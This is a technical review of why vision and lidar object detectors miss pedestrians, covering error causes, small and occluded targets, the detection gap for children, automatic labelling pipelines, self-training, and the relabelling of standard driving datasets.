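The detector could miss the child behind the van in the street image at any of five points. With a missing proposal, no candidate region overlaps her well enough, so the later steps never process that part of the image. With failed refinement, a region fits her at first, but the detector adjusts its edges so badly that it no longer does. In class confusion, the classifier gives a well-fitting region a high score for the wrong class, such as cyclist. In background confusion, it gives the region no high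 score for any class. In suppression, NMS deletes a good box because it overlaps a higher-scoring box that fits her worse. Miller and colleagues call this last error a failure of classifier calibration, because the best-fitting box should have had the highest score.

To find the cause, the procedure starts with the refined boxes and their scores just before NMS:

1. If a refined box fits the object and scores at least 0.3 for the right class, the cause is suppression.
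2. If refined boxes fit but none scores 0.3 for the right class, and at least one scores 0.3 or more for another class, the cause is class confusion.
3. If refined boxes fit but no class reaches 0.3, the cause is background confusion.
4. If no refined box fits but a proposal did before refinement, the cause is failed refinement.
5. If no proposal fitted either, the cause is a missing proposal.

Suppose there are three refined boxes near the child, with IoUs of 0.72, 0.58 and 0.41 and pedestrian scores of 0.22, 0.26 and 0.55. The first two boxes fit her, but neither reaches 0.3 for any class, so the cause is background confusion. The third scores well but doesn't fit her, so an engineer who looked only at the output would see one slightly misplaced pedestrian box and might blame the refinement step.

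This misdiagnosis is easy to make. TIDE, a tool that sorts errors by the detector's output, attributed about 40% of the missed COCO objects to badly placed boxes, sometimes combined with a wrong class, but according to Miller and colleagues, the refinement step caused at most 2.5% of the misses.

The procedure never attributes a missed object to the backbone, because the backbone neither places nor classifies boxes. If a pedestrian is missed because it leaves only a faint trace in the feature maps, the procedure counts the miss under another mechanism, such as background confusion. The results also depend on the detection threshold. An object with a score of 0.29 counts as background confusion, although it would have passed a threshold of 0.25.

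### Where the two detectors lost objects

The table gives each mechanism's share of the missed COCO objects. The last two columns multiply these shares by the overall miss rates.

| Mechanism | Share of Faster R-CNN's misses | Share of RetinaNet's misses | Lost per 1,000 objects, Faster R-CNN | Lost per 1,000 objects, RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% | 58 | 19 |
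| Failed refinement | 2.5% | 0.1% | 7 | 0 |
| Class confusion | 12.2% | 9.5% | 35 | 31 |
| Background confusion | 58.2% | 77.9% | 168 | 255 |
| Suppression | 7.1% | 6.6% | 20 | 22 |

Background confusion is the main cause of misses in both detectors. Their differences follow from their designs. Faster R-CNN discards most candidate regions before classification, including some that contain objects. RetinaNet keeps every anchor, so its classifier has to reject far more background. Using a larger backbone hardly changed the share of misses from each cause and lowered the overall miss rates by only about two percentage points.

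Miller and colleagues attribute the background confusion to background regions vastly outnumbering objects in training. Missing labels also lower the scores of objects, as the PASCAL VOC experiment showed. If 60% of the pedestrians who look like the child had no box, her score would fall from 0.64 to 0.26, and the procedure would record background confusion. Miller and colleagues counted the objects lost at the stage where missing labels do most harm, but they did not vary the labels, so their results can't show how many of those objects were lost because of missing labels.

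The share of misses due to each cause also depends on the images. In pictures from robots exploring underground spaces, background confusion caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. When a person rotated everyday objects in front of a humanoid robot, class confusion was the most common cause, probably because the training images showed few such viewpoints. None of the datasets consisted of driving images, so the shares could differ again for a car's camera.

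### Small objects on a coarse grid

In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues compared the sizes of missed objects in five datasets. Missing proposals and failed refinement mostly affected small objects, for both detectors and in nearly all the datasets. Class confusion tended to affect larger objects, perhaps because a large box, such as one around a table, also contains chairs and cups. The comparison covers only objects that the detectors missed, so it doesn't measure how much more often they miss small objects than large ones.

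Some simple geometry, not taken from either study, suggests why small objects are hard to propose and to box. If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person's height in the image is 1,000 times their real height divided by their distance. At 50 metres, an adult 1.7 metres tall measures 34 pixels and a child 1.1 metres tall measures 22. If a box is about 0.4 times as wide as it is tall, their boxes are 14 and 9 pixels wide. Detectors commonly use feature maps with strides of 8, 16 and 32, where the stride is the number of image pixels from one cell to the next.

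| | Adult at 50 m | Child at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Box in pixels (width × height) | 14 × 34 | 9 × 22 |
| Cells at stride 8 | 1.8 × 4.3 | 1.1 × 2.8 |
| Cells at stride 16 | 0.9 × 2.1 | 0.6 × 1.4 |
| Cells at stride 32 | 0.4 × 1.1 | 0.3 × 0.7 |

At stride 16, the child is narrower than one cell. The value in that cell also depends on the surrounding road and buildings, because the cell's receptive field is much larger than the cell itself.

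These sizes are realistic for a braking system. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a road dataset from the sensor maker LYNRED, cites a US rule that a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. For a child one metre tall, it sets the detection threshold at 16.5 or 23.3 pixels, depending on the sensor. More than 35% of the people labelled in this dataset, and in a comparable one from another manufacturer, are at most 29 pixels tall.

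The same sideways shift also lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a box is w pixels wide and a second box of the same size lies d pixels to the side, their IoU is (w − d)/(w + d). A shift of 4 pixels gives an IoU of 0.56 for the adult and 0.38 for the child, so only the adult's box still counts as a match. The IoU falls to 0.5 when the shift reaches a third of the box's width, which is 3 pixels for the child.

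The spacing of the anchors can produce such a shift before the detector makes any mistake. With a stride of 8, the nearest anchor centre may be 4 pixels to the side of the child. Even an anchor of exactly her size and at her height in the image would then have an IoU of only 0.38. The detector can find her only if it moves the anchor to the right place, and it has to predict this movement from about three cells.

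An experiment by Braun and colleagues on EuroCity Persons separates the effect of the coarse grid from other causes of missed pedestrians. They enlarged the images by a factor of 1.3 for both training and testing, interpolating between the existing pixels. This adds no detail and leaves the labels unchanged, but each pedestrian covers more grid cells and anchors. The miss rate fell from 23.4% to 17.1% for small pedestrians (30 to 60 pixels tall), but only from 35.4% to 33.9% for partly hidden ones. A substantial part of that detector's failure to find small pedestrians therefore came from the coarse grid, not from the labels or a lack of visible detail.

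Enlarging the images also takes more computing time, which slowed the detector considerably in this case. A car can also use other sensors, such as lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that a pedestrian's distance and apparent size affected the performance of camera-based detectors more than that of lidar-based ones.

Misplaced boxes in the training labels add to the geometric problem. In *Noise-Robust Tiny Object Localization with Flows* (2026), Sun, Yang and colleagues shifted the centres of training boxes by random amounts, typically about 3 pixels, and tested the detector against unaltered labels. Average precision fell by 40% overall and by 67% for tiny objects (less than 16 pixels across). The images came from AI-TOD, an aerial dataset, so the drops may differ in size for images from a car's camera.

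Braun and colleagues ran a similar test on street images. Shifting a fifth of the training boxes by four pixels, both vertically and sideways, raised the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians only from 9.4% to 9.8%. Shifting half of them raised it to 12.3%. These pedestrians were over 40 pixels tall, so the same shift would probably have harmed detection of smaller ones more. Three other people relabelled 1,000 fully visible pedestrians from the actual dataset, and for those up to 200 pixels tall, the positions of the box sides differed by less than 1.4 pixels on average.

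### Pedestrians behind vans and other people

If a van hides 60% of a child, a region around her whole body shows mostly van. The classifier scores the region using the features inside it, and features from the van's paint and windows can outweigh those from her head and shoulders.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested pedestrian detectors trained on CityPersons and found that hiding any body joint significantly raised the miss rate. In a typical case, a car hid all but the pedestrian's head and upper body. Braun and colleagues found that their detector had particular difficulty with pedestrians whose heads were hidden, and suggest that this is because such examples are rare in training images.

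Crowds cause a related problem. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows example images in which a standard detector often merged the features of neighbouring people into a single diffuse blob. These images illustrate the advantages of a competing method, so they may not be typical.

The way annotators draw boxes can make partly hidden pedestrians harder to learn, even when the annotators follow the guidelines perfectly. In EuroCity Persons, annotators estimated the full extent of each partly hidden person because this helps later steps such as tracking. Suppose a child is standing behind a van and 40% of the child's full-body box is visible. A box drawn exactly around the visible part has an IoU of 0.4 with the full-body label, so it counts as a miss in testing. In training, the second stage treats the same region as background because its IoU is below 0.5. The classifier therefore learns that a region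 filled by a child's head and shoulders is background, and that a larger region filled mostly by a van is a pedestrian. Labelling only the visible part would avoid this contradiction, but the tracker would then receive a box that grows as the child walks out from behind the van.

NMS can also delete correct detections when people stand close together. If two pedestrians have boxes of the same size and at the same height, each 20 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 6 pixels, the boxes share 14 pixels of a combined width of 26, an IoU of 0.54. With the usual limit of 0.5, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box even though both fit perfectly. The same happens to any two such boxes offset by less than a third of their width.

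Miller and colleagues' procedure would record the deleted pedestrian as a calibration failure, because NMS removed a correct box. But better scores would not have prevented a loss, since NMS would still have removed one of the two boxes. Braun and colleagues observed such losses in EuroCity Persons, where images from Lyon contain an average of 9.5 pedestrians. They point out that a higher IoU limit would keep more boxes around neighbouring pedestrians but also leave more duplicates around single pedestrians.

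### What labels can cause, and what newer designs remove

The next table combines the five mechanisms with the types of labelling error introduced earlier. Its last column is inferred from the detectors' designs, because Miller and colleagues left anchor-free and transformer-based detectors to future work.

| Mechanism | Part that labels can play | Without anchors or NMS |
|---|---|---|
| Missing proposal | Missing labels can worsen it in Faster R-CNN; a coarse grid causes it by itself | Badly fitting anchors disappear, coarse feature maps remain |
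| Failed refinement | Misplaced boxes can cause it | Remains |
| Class confusion | Wrong class labels can cause it | Remains |
| Background confusion | Missing labels can cause it | Remains |
| Suppression | Misplaced and missing boxes can worsen it; crowding causes it by itself | Disappears without NMS |

Missing labels can lower the scores that Faster R-CNN's proposal network gives to pedestrians, so that their regions rank too low to reach the classifier. Wu and colleagues found no such harm when 30% of labels were omitted at random, but annotators who consistently skip distant pedestrians could do more damage. RetinaNet can lose an object this way only if no anchor fits it and refinement doesn't move one into place. Labels don't affect where the anchors lie, but misplaced boxes in the training labels could make the refinement less accurate.

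Misplaced boxes can cause failed refinement, though a test will not reveal this if its labels have the same systematic error.

A worse box can suppress a better one because of the training rules. Every region with an IoU of at least 0.5 gets the same class label, so the classifier doesn't learn to give a region with an IoU of 0.95 a higher score than one with 0.55. A misplaced box in the training labels makes this worse, because the regions that match it best are a poor fit for the real pedestrian.

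A missing label in a crowd can have a similar effect. Suppose only one of the two pedestrians standing 6 pixels apart is labelled. A region exactly around the unlabelled one has an IoU of 0.54 with the neighbour's label, so training treats it as an example of the neighbour. The network then learns to move the region's box away from the person it fits and onto the neighbour.

Some newer detectors predict an object's centre and height directly, so they need no anchors, but most of them still use NMS. Query-based detectors output a fixed number of boxes, and training assigns each labelled object to exactly one of them, which teaches the network to avoid duplicates without NMS. This lets the detector keep boxes for two objects that are close together. But suppression caused only about 7% of the misses on COCO, so removing NMS would not prevent most misses outside crowds.

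Small objects also remain difficult for these designs. Sun and colleagues report that DINO, a query-based detector, reached an average precision of 37.6% on medium-sized objects in AI-TOD but only 9.9% on the smallest. This was still better than the older Faster R-CNN, which scored 0.0% on the smallest objects. A finer feature map also helped, raising the average precision of FCOS, a detector without anchors, from 12.0% to 15.1% over all sizes.

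### Miss rates for small and hidden pedestrians

*Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results on CityPersons for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. The table shows the detectors that did best and worst on heavily hidden pedestrians, along with Cascade R-CNN and the 2018 results of Braun and colleagues on EuroCity Persons. Detectors published since 2022 may do better. As before, the miss rate is averaged over several permitted false-alarm rates.

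| Dataset and detector | Mostly visible | Small | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, F2DNet | 8.7% | – | 32.6% |
| CityPersons, Cascade R-CNN | 9.2% | – | 36.9% |
| CityPersons, PRNet | 10.8% | – | 53.3% |
| EuroCity Persons, Faster R-CNN | 8.1% | 17.1% | 33.9% |
| EuroCity Persons, YOLOv3 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 37.0% |
| EuroCity Persons, SSD | 10.5% | 20.5% | 42.0% |

In CityPersons, "heavily hidden" means that less than 65% of the pedestrian is visible, but in EuroCity Persons it means that 40 to 80% is hidden. Both groups exclude the smallest pedestrians, with a minimum height of 50 pixels in CityPersons and 40 in EuroCity Persons. Tiny boxes alone therefore do not explain the high miss rates for hidden pedestrians.

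*Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports a similar result on KITTI, where a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were farther away on average, at 16.9 metres compared with 13.2. Distance probably explains little of the difference in miss rates, because an adult 16.9 metres from the camera assumed above would still be about 100 pixels tall.

Missing labels probably explain little of the EuroCity Persons results. Braun and colleagues looked for unlabelled pedestrians in the test images by checking places where their detector reported a person but there was no label. They counted 230 over 32 pixels tall and estimated that the detector had missed another 99. The total of 329 is about 0.7% of the 48,000 labelled pedestrians. If the training labels were equally complete and the omissions random, the earlier formula would give a loss in score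 of less than one hundredth. Yet the best detector missed a third of the heavily hidden pedestrians.

However, the omissions may not be random. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* shows a person almost completely hidden by a car whom the original annotators had probably overlooked. Hidden pedestrians are hard for both annotators and detectors to see, so both can miss the same person without the annotators' error causing the detector's. Labels still matter, since Braun and colleagues' detector missed far more hidden pedestrians when such pedestrians were left out of its training.

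Standard benchmarks also leave out some of the pedestrians who matter most to a driver. The usual CityPersons score covers only people who are at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show an image in which this rule excludes someone directly in front of the car. They instead sorted the pedestrians in the test images by what hides them and how close they are:

- 348 were clearly visible and near
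- 1,269 were clearly visible and distant
- 364 were partly hidden by objects in the scene
- 438 were partly hidden by other people
- 130 were partly hidden by both

"Near" meant at least 190 pixels tall, or within about 22 metres, the distance they estimate an automatic braking system needs at 30 km/h on a road with poor grip.

They then trained 44 detectors without anchors, 11 for each of four designs. Depending on the design, the average miss rate was 3.8 to 5.2% for near pedestrians and 9.0 to 12.4% for distant ones. With a detection threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors found every near pedestrian. Such a low threshold lets through many false detections. The highest threshold that still kept misses to a minimum varied greatly between training runs of the same design, so an engineer would have to set the threshold separately for each trained network.

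The boundary between near and distant also depends on speed. At 50 km/h, the same braking formula gives a distance of about 45 metres. An adult that far away would be only about 93 pixels tall in these images, so many pedestrians in the "distant" group would be close enough to matter at that speed.

### Children and adults

Children appear smaller than adults at the same distance, so detectors should miss them more often. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that detectors performed clearly worse on children, and *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a larger scale. Two people independently marked 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images as children or adults, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Only 591 were children. The researchers then ran eight existing detectors on the images.

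| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% |
| Average of all eight | 23.8% | 43.9% |

All eight detectors missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. The gap ranged from 13 to 30 percentage points and averaged 20. These figures are based on the plain share of pedestrians missed, without the averaging over false alarms, so they are not comparable with the rates in the previous table.

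Li and colleagues suggest small boxes as an explanation. They show that children tend to have smaller boxes than adults, and that missed pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes than detected ones. This fits the geometry above, but separating size from other causes would require comparing children and adults of the same height in pixels. With the camera assumed earlier, a 1.1-metre child at 20 metres and a 1.7-metre adult at 31 metres are both 55 pixels tall. If detectors still missed the child more often, something other than image size would have to explain the difference.

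The study included only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, so the gap does not come from tiny, distant figures that cover one or two cells. These criteria also exclude cases such as a child emerging from behind a parked car.

One remaining possible explanation is a shortage of children in the training data. Li and colleagues removed up to 80% of the adults from the test data, and the gap remained. This rules out an effect of the test set's composition, but the detectors were already trained, so the test could not show whether a shortage of children in the training data mattered. Posture may also contribute. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* found higher miss rates for pedestrians seen from the side and for those standing with their legs together, but Li and colleagues did not record posture.

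The average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The night-time rate for children is less certain because it is based on few children.

Missing labels could have affected these results in two ways. If annotators overlooked children more often than adults in the training images, the detectors would have learned to give children lower scores. If they also overlooked children in the test images, the miss rates would not include those children, and the real gap could be wider than the measured one. Li and colleagues added ages only to pedestrians who already had boxes, so neither omission can be detected from their data.

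## nuScenes labelled by software: which pedestrians the automatic labels omit

Labelling a driving dataset for 3D detection means drawing 3D boxes around objects that a lidar has recorded as scattered points, which is slow and expensive. Baur, Moosmann and Geiger (2024) point out in *LISO* that labels transfer poorly between lidar models and mounting positions, so a carmaker that changes its sensor must redo much of the labelling. Software can also look for any object named in a text prompt, such as a stroller or a dog, while human annotators label only the classes on their list.

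*AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that labelled the training part of nuScenes, a dataset of camera images and lidar measurements, in about 50 hours on four graphics processors. The program missed about half of the pedestrians that human annotators had labelled, and most of those it missed had very few lidar points on them.

### How the program makes a box

"Amodal" refers to the full extent of an object, including the parts out of sight. AmodalBox estimates this extent in six steps:

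1. Grounding DINO, a detection model, finds objects in the camera images from text prompts. SAM 2, a segmentation model, outlines each object and follows it from frame to frame.
2. The program projects the lidar points onto the image and assigns those inside the outline to the object.
3. It picks the frame with the largest outline, and a generative model turns that image into a complete 3D shape.
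4. It renders the shape from several angles and matches the best rendering with the photograph. This pairs lidar points on the real object with points on the generated shape.
5. It searches for the size, position and heading that bring as many pairs as possible to within 0.3 metres of each other. It accepts an alignment only if at least ten pairs fit.
6. It draws a box around the aligned shape.

The researchers asked ChatGPT for a typical size for each class, which the program uses to keep the shape from growing far too large. If an object stands still, the program pools its lidar points from all frames. If it moves, the program keeps the size from the best frame but finds the position and heading again in each of the remaining frames.

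Step five explains many of the omissions. A walking pedestrian with five lidar points cannot supply ten pairs in one frame. Someone standing still may reach ten once the program pools the frames, which could be how it labelled some of the pedestrians with the fewest points.

### Half of the pedestrians have no box

Lee and colleagues compared the automatic labels with the human ones. They counted a pedestrian as found if the centre of an automatic box lay within 2 metres of the centre of the human box. By this measure, AmodalBox found 47.8% of the pedestrians, and 94.9% of its pedestrian boxes were correct.

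The table also includes OpenBox (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier program built on the same detection and segmentation models. To label a pedestrian, OpenBox groups nearby lidar points into clusters, keeps the clusters that agree with the outline in the image, and fits a box tightly around the points visible in a single frame. It does not generate a shape for the pedestrian.

| Lidar points on the pedestrian | Found by OpenBox | Found by AmodalBox | Share of labelled pedestrians |
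|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 40.3% | 15.6% | 46% |
| 6–15 | 66.2% | 63.0% | 33% |
| 16–40 | 74.3% | 96.3% | 12% |
| More than 40 | 67.9% | 98.6% | 9% |
| Precision | 78.8% | 94.9% | – |

AmodalBox's recall ranges from 15.6% to 98.6% across the rows, whereas random omissions would have produced a recall of about 48% in every row. Multiplying the shares by the miss rates shows that about 99% of the omitted pedestrians had 15 points or fewer. These omissions are systematic in the same sense as those of the human teams, because how an object appears to the sensor predicts whether it has a box.

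These pedestrians are likely to be distant, small or partly hidden, according to a geometric calculation that comes from neither paper. Suppose a lidar takes measurements 1.3 degrees apart vertically and 0.33 degrees apart horizontally. An adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide then reflects about 16 points at 20 metres and about four at 40 metres, because doubling the distance quarters the number. A child 1.1 metres tall and 0.35 metres wide reflects about seven points at 20 metres, as does an adult with 60% of the body behind a van. At 20 metres, the fully visible adult is therefore in a group with 96% recall, while the child and the partly hidden adult are in one with 63%.

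### Missing labels against false ones

Neither program is better in every respect. OpenBox's recall is about 55% when weighted by the shares in the table. For every 1,000 labelled pedestrians, it would therefore draw about 550 correct boxes and 150 false ones, compared with 480 and 26 for AmodalBox. OpenBox would find about 70 more pedestrians but draw about 120 more false boxes.

A false box teaches the detector to treat background as a pedestrian, which is the opposite effect to that of a missing box. False boxes can be systematic too. AmodalBox sometimes labels a car reflected in a shop window, because the flat glass returns lidar points much like those from the side of a vehicle. A few boxes counted as false may also be correct, since human annotators miss objects. In the Waymo Open Dataset, another driving dataset, OpenBox labelled vehicles in the opposite lane that had no human label.

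OpenBox misses about a third of the pedestrians with more than 40 lidar points, whom AmodalBox nearly always finds. Lee and colleagues show Waymo objects that had enough lidar points before OpenBox's clean-up step removed those points, which may explain some of these misses. Because the two programs miss different pedestrians, their labels complement each other. On Waymo, a detector trained on AmodalBox's labels alone had a pedestrian AP of 55.9, one trained on OpenBox's alone had 58.0, and one trained on the combined labels had 65.2.

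These three figures use an IoU threshold of 0.3 for a correct detection. At a threshold of 0.5, they fall to 6.4, 17.1 and 20.7. The automatic boxes for pedestrians therefore also fit badly, which does not show in the nuScenes comparison because it accepts any box within 2 metres.

### What detectors learned from the labels

A detector trained on AmodalBox's labels inherits their gaps to some degree. Lee and colleagues tested this by changing one rule so that, for pedestrians with at most 15 lidar points, the program skipped the alignment and fitted a box tightly around the points, as OpenBox does. They trained one detector on the original labels and another on the amended labels, then tested both on human-labelled nuScenes images.

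| Training labels | Pedestrian AP | Vehicle AP | Cyclist AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmodalBox | 46.7 | 59.5 | 25.1 |
| AmodalBox with the rule for sparse pedestrians | 62.0 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
| OpenBox, as published earlier | 62.7 | 40.9 | 5.2 |

The new rule raised pedestrian AP by 15.3 points and hardly changed the other classes. This is good evidence that the missing labels, and not only the scarcity of lidar points, made the detector worse at finding pedestrians. Unlike the PASCAL VOC experiment, it does not separate the harm of treating unlabelled objects as background from the harm of losing training examples. The rule also changed the boxes that AmodalBox had already drawn around pedestrians with few lidar points.

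AP may understate the problem for a system with a fixed detection threshold. By the earlier formula, a pedestrian's score tends towards the share of look-alike pedestrians who have a box. Training on AmodalBox's labels would give scores of about 0.16 to pedestrians with 1–5 points, 0.63 to those with 6–15, and 0.96 or more to the rest. A threshold of 0.3 would discard the first group, which is 46% of labelled pedestrians. With OpenBox's labels, the same group would score about 0.40 and pass. Real detectors use more complicated losses, so these scores are only a rough guide.

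A detector can also find the kinds of pedestrians that its training labels mostly omit. In a separate comparison with ten classes, a detector trained on AmodalBox's original labels reached a pedestrian AP of 63.2. The protocol differed, so this figure is not comparable with the 46.7 above. But AP cannot exceed recall, so the detector probably found a larger share of pedestrians in the test images than the 47.8% its training labels covered. Many of these detections could still have confidence scores below the threshold used in practice.

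Lee and colleagues also sorted their results by distance and number of lidar points, for all classes together. In the third of objects with the fewest points, mAP was between 4 and 7 at every distance up to 40 metres. A detector trained on a competing program's labels scored lower, but the comparison included no detector trained on human labels, so it cannot show how much of the low mAP comes from the labels.

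The OpenBox paper does test such a detector, on a dataset from the company Lyft. Between 30 and 50 metres, AP was 70.3 after training on human labels and 50.6 after training on OpenBox's. Between 50 and 80 metres, the scores were 49.6 and 19.5, respectively. Both detectors did worse at the longer range, and the gap between them widened from about 20 points to 30. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that lidar returns at long range are too sparse to position a box accurately. These results also combine all classes, so the gap for pedestrians may differ.

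### Training on a model's own labels

After training a detector on automatic labels, developers can use its predictions, called pseudo-labels, for another round of training. This is called self-training. The detector could find objects that the first labels omitted, but if it has learned to omit them too, self-training could make the gaps permanent.

The formula suggests that the outcome depends on how many objects of a kind start with labels. Suppose developers keep detections that score above 0.5. Pedestrians with 6–15 points, at 0.63, would all receive boxes in the next round. Those with 1–5 points, at 0.16, would lose the few boxes they had, and their score would then tend to zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would not help them, but with OpenBox's labels the same group would then receive boxes. In practice, pedestrians within a group differ, so the change would be less abrupt. Lee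 and colleagues did not use their detectors to make new labels, so the evidence on repeated rounds comes from other systems.

LISO, a method by Baur and colleagues, initially labels only objects that move faster than 1 metre per second, so its labels systematically omit parked cars and treat them as background. After one stage of training, the detector nevertheless scored an AP of 0.208 on still objects in the Waymo dataset. After several rounds of self-training it scored 0.322, close to the 0.350 for moving objects. The detector receives a single lidar frame, which contains no information about motion, so it cannot distinguish a parked car from a moving one. The omission therefore has the same effect as a random one.

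LISO continued to miss distant objects with very few lidar points, a shortage that is visible in a single frame. Baur and colleagues call such misses a general problem for methods without human labels. Pedestrian AP rose only from 0.029 to 0.055, while the same detector design reached 0.513 with human labels. Part of that gap is an artefact, because LISO does not predict classes and the researchers assigned its false detections to classes at random. Another part may come from LISO's filters, which discard boxes with a footprint below 0.35 square metres. A person who takes up 0.5 by 0.6 metres has a footprint of only 0.3 square metres.

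Repeating the training is not enough by itself. *Towards Unsupervised Object Detection from LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared plain self-training with its proposed method, OYSTER, on the PandaSet driving dataset. Both began with boxes around clusters of lidar points. The table combines results for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, at an IoU threshold of 0.3.

| Training | AP | Recall |
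|---|---|---|
| Plain, first round | 21.6 | 42.0% |
| Plain, two more rounds | 20.1 | 42.2% |
| OYSTER, first round | 32.3 | 51.6% |
| OYSTER, two more rounds | 43.5 | 58.6% |
| OYSTER, another round with corrected box sizes | 43.5 | 62.8% |

Plain repetition barely changed recall but lowered AP. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AP fell from 15.5 to 12.5. The loop did not correct the omissions or noticeably add to them, but the ranking of its detections got worse.

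OYSTER uses information that plain repetition lacks. It first trains on nearby objects, whose clusters are reliable, and randomly removes lidar rays to make some of these objects resemble distant ones. It then tracks objects through the recording. If the detector misses a car for a few frames but finds it before and after, the tracker fills the gap. OYSTER leaves objects that appear only briefly out of the loss instead of treating them as background, so the detector is not penalized for detecting what may be a pedestrian.

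Confident detections are a biased sample. Most are easy cases, near the car and unobstructed, according to *Exploiting Playbacks in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Object Detection* (2021). The paper addresses this bias by tracking objects through the recorded drive, which adds distant and partly hidden ones to the labels.

Automatic labels can also mark objects that are not there. *Label-Efficient 3D Object Detection For Road-Side Units* (2024) reports that self-training found objects missing from the first labels, but that some false detections scored highly enough to be used as labels in the next round. The model then became more certain of them, and the researchers had to correct it with human labels. Baur and colleagues recommend starting with few but reliable boxes for this reason. OpenBox's better pedestrian AP seems to support starting with more boxes, even if they are less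 reliable, but its detector trained on the labels only once, so false boxes could not accumulate over later rounds.

In *Shelf-Supervised Cross-Modal Pre-Training for 3D Object Detection* (2024), a single round of self-training improved average precision significantly and reduced errors in estimating which way objects faced.

### Two networks that filter each other's labels

Developers can try to remove bad labels instead of producing new ones. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* does this with 2D boxes from OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects described in words. OWLv2 is too slow to run in a car, so the paper uses its labels to train YOLOv5, a smaller detector that takes a third of the time per image.

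Two copies of YOLOv5 filter each other's labels by co-teaching, as in Chadwick and Newman's experiment. Each copy trains only on the anchors with the lowest loss in the other. The selection loss covers only anchors matched to an OWLv2 box and measures how far the predicted box and class differ from the label. The share of anchors they discard rises from zero to 20% over the first 150 epochs.

The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on three driving datasets. ACDC consists of scenes in difficult conditions such as fog and rain.

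| Dataset | OWLv2 labels, standard training | OWLv2 labels, co-teaching | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 31.1 | 46.6 | 90.3 |
| ACDC | 20.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 |
| BDD100K | 32.1 | 43.2 | 51.9 |

Co-teaching improved the result on all three datasets and outperformed a version that discarded whole images. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since the standard detector trained for 200 epochs and the co-taught pair for 300. On KITTI, co-teaching closed only about a quarter of the gap to human labels. On ACDC, it came close to the score obtained with human labels, but that score was also low.

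Filtering cannot add missing labels because the selection rule ranks only anchors that match an existing box. If OWLv2 missed a pedestrian, the rule ranks no anchor over her, so neither network can select her for the other. Filtering may even worsen the omissions if the discarded 20% includes correct boxes around the kinds of pedestrians that OWLv2 seldom labels.

Better labels can still indirectly help a detector find more objects. In one snowy scene, the co-taught detector found three distant cars that the standard one missed. This is a chosen example, and the paper does not report recall by object size, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether it also happens with pedestrians.

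Human labels made a much larger difference on KITTI. Replacing a tenth of the OWLv2 labels with human ones raised mAP from 46.6 to 58.0, and replacing a quarter raised it to 77.8. The researchers attribute these gains mainly to objects that OWLv2 had not labelled. By comparison, increasing the automatically labelled images from 90% to 100% of the training set raised mAP only from 44.2 to 46.6.

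## KITTI, COCO, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC labelled again: what the old labels concealed

The experiments with automatic labels took human labels as the standard, but human labels have gaps too. Gaps in test labels are especially easy to overlook, because a detector loses no points for missing an unlabelled object. In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published new labels for KITTI, COCO, PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes. Their annotators marked 60% more objects in KITTI than the old labels contain and 40% more in COCO. Much of that difference comes from what the original makers chose to label, but the rest includes objects they missed.

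### Points, boxes and votes

The annotators worked in three stages. First, three people went through each image once for every class and put a point on each object they found. Each saw the points already placed and added missing ones, including doubtful cases. Two people then handled each point, drawing a tight box around the object or correcting the existing box. Finally, at least 11 people looked at each box and chose a class, or "can't solve" if they could not tell.

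The votes give every box a probability for each class, and Penquitt and colleagues call this set of probabilities a soft label. If nine of 11 people choose "pedestrian", the probability of that class is 0.82. Some boxes received as many as 44 votes. A box entered the new dataset only if one class had a probability above 0.5. The 5,000 hours of annotation cost about €22,500, at €4.50 an hour.

The voting screen listed a proposed class first, which swayed some voters. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposed class received 90% of the votes on average, but only 73% when other annotators judged the same objects without a proposal. Penquitt and colleagues partly corrected the probabilities for this bias. They found no such bias in KITTI.

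The relabelling covered all 7,481 KITTI images with public labels, 11,540 PASCAL VOC images and the 5,000 COCO validation images. In Cityscapes, the 500 validation images were relabelled from scratch, but the 2,975 training images only had missing objects added. Experts then searched 600 random images from each dataset, and all 500 Cityscapes validation images, for objects missing from the old or new labels.

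| Dataset | Old labels | New labels | Change | Visible objects missing from old labels | Visible objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | +60.0% | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | +40.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| PASCAL VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | +8.6% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | +5.1% | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The new labels are more complete, but they still have gaps. In PASCAL VOC, 1,075 boxes appeared only in the old labels, and manual reviewers accepted 1,021 of them as real objects that the new annotators had missed.

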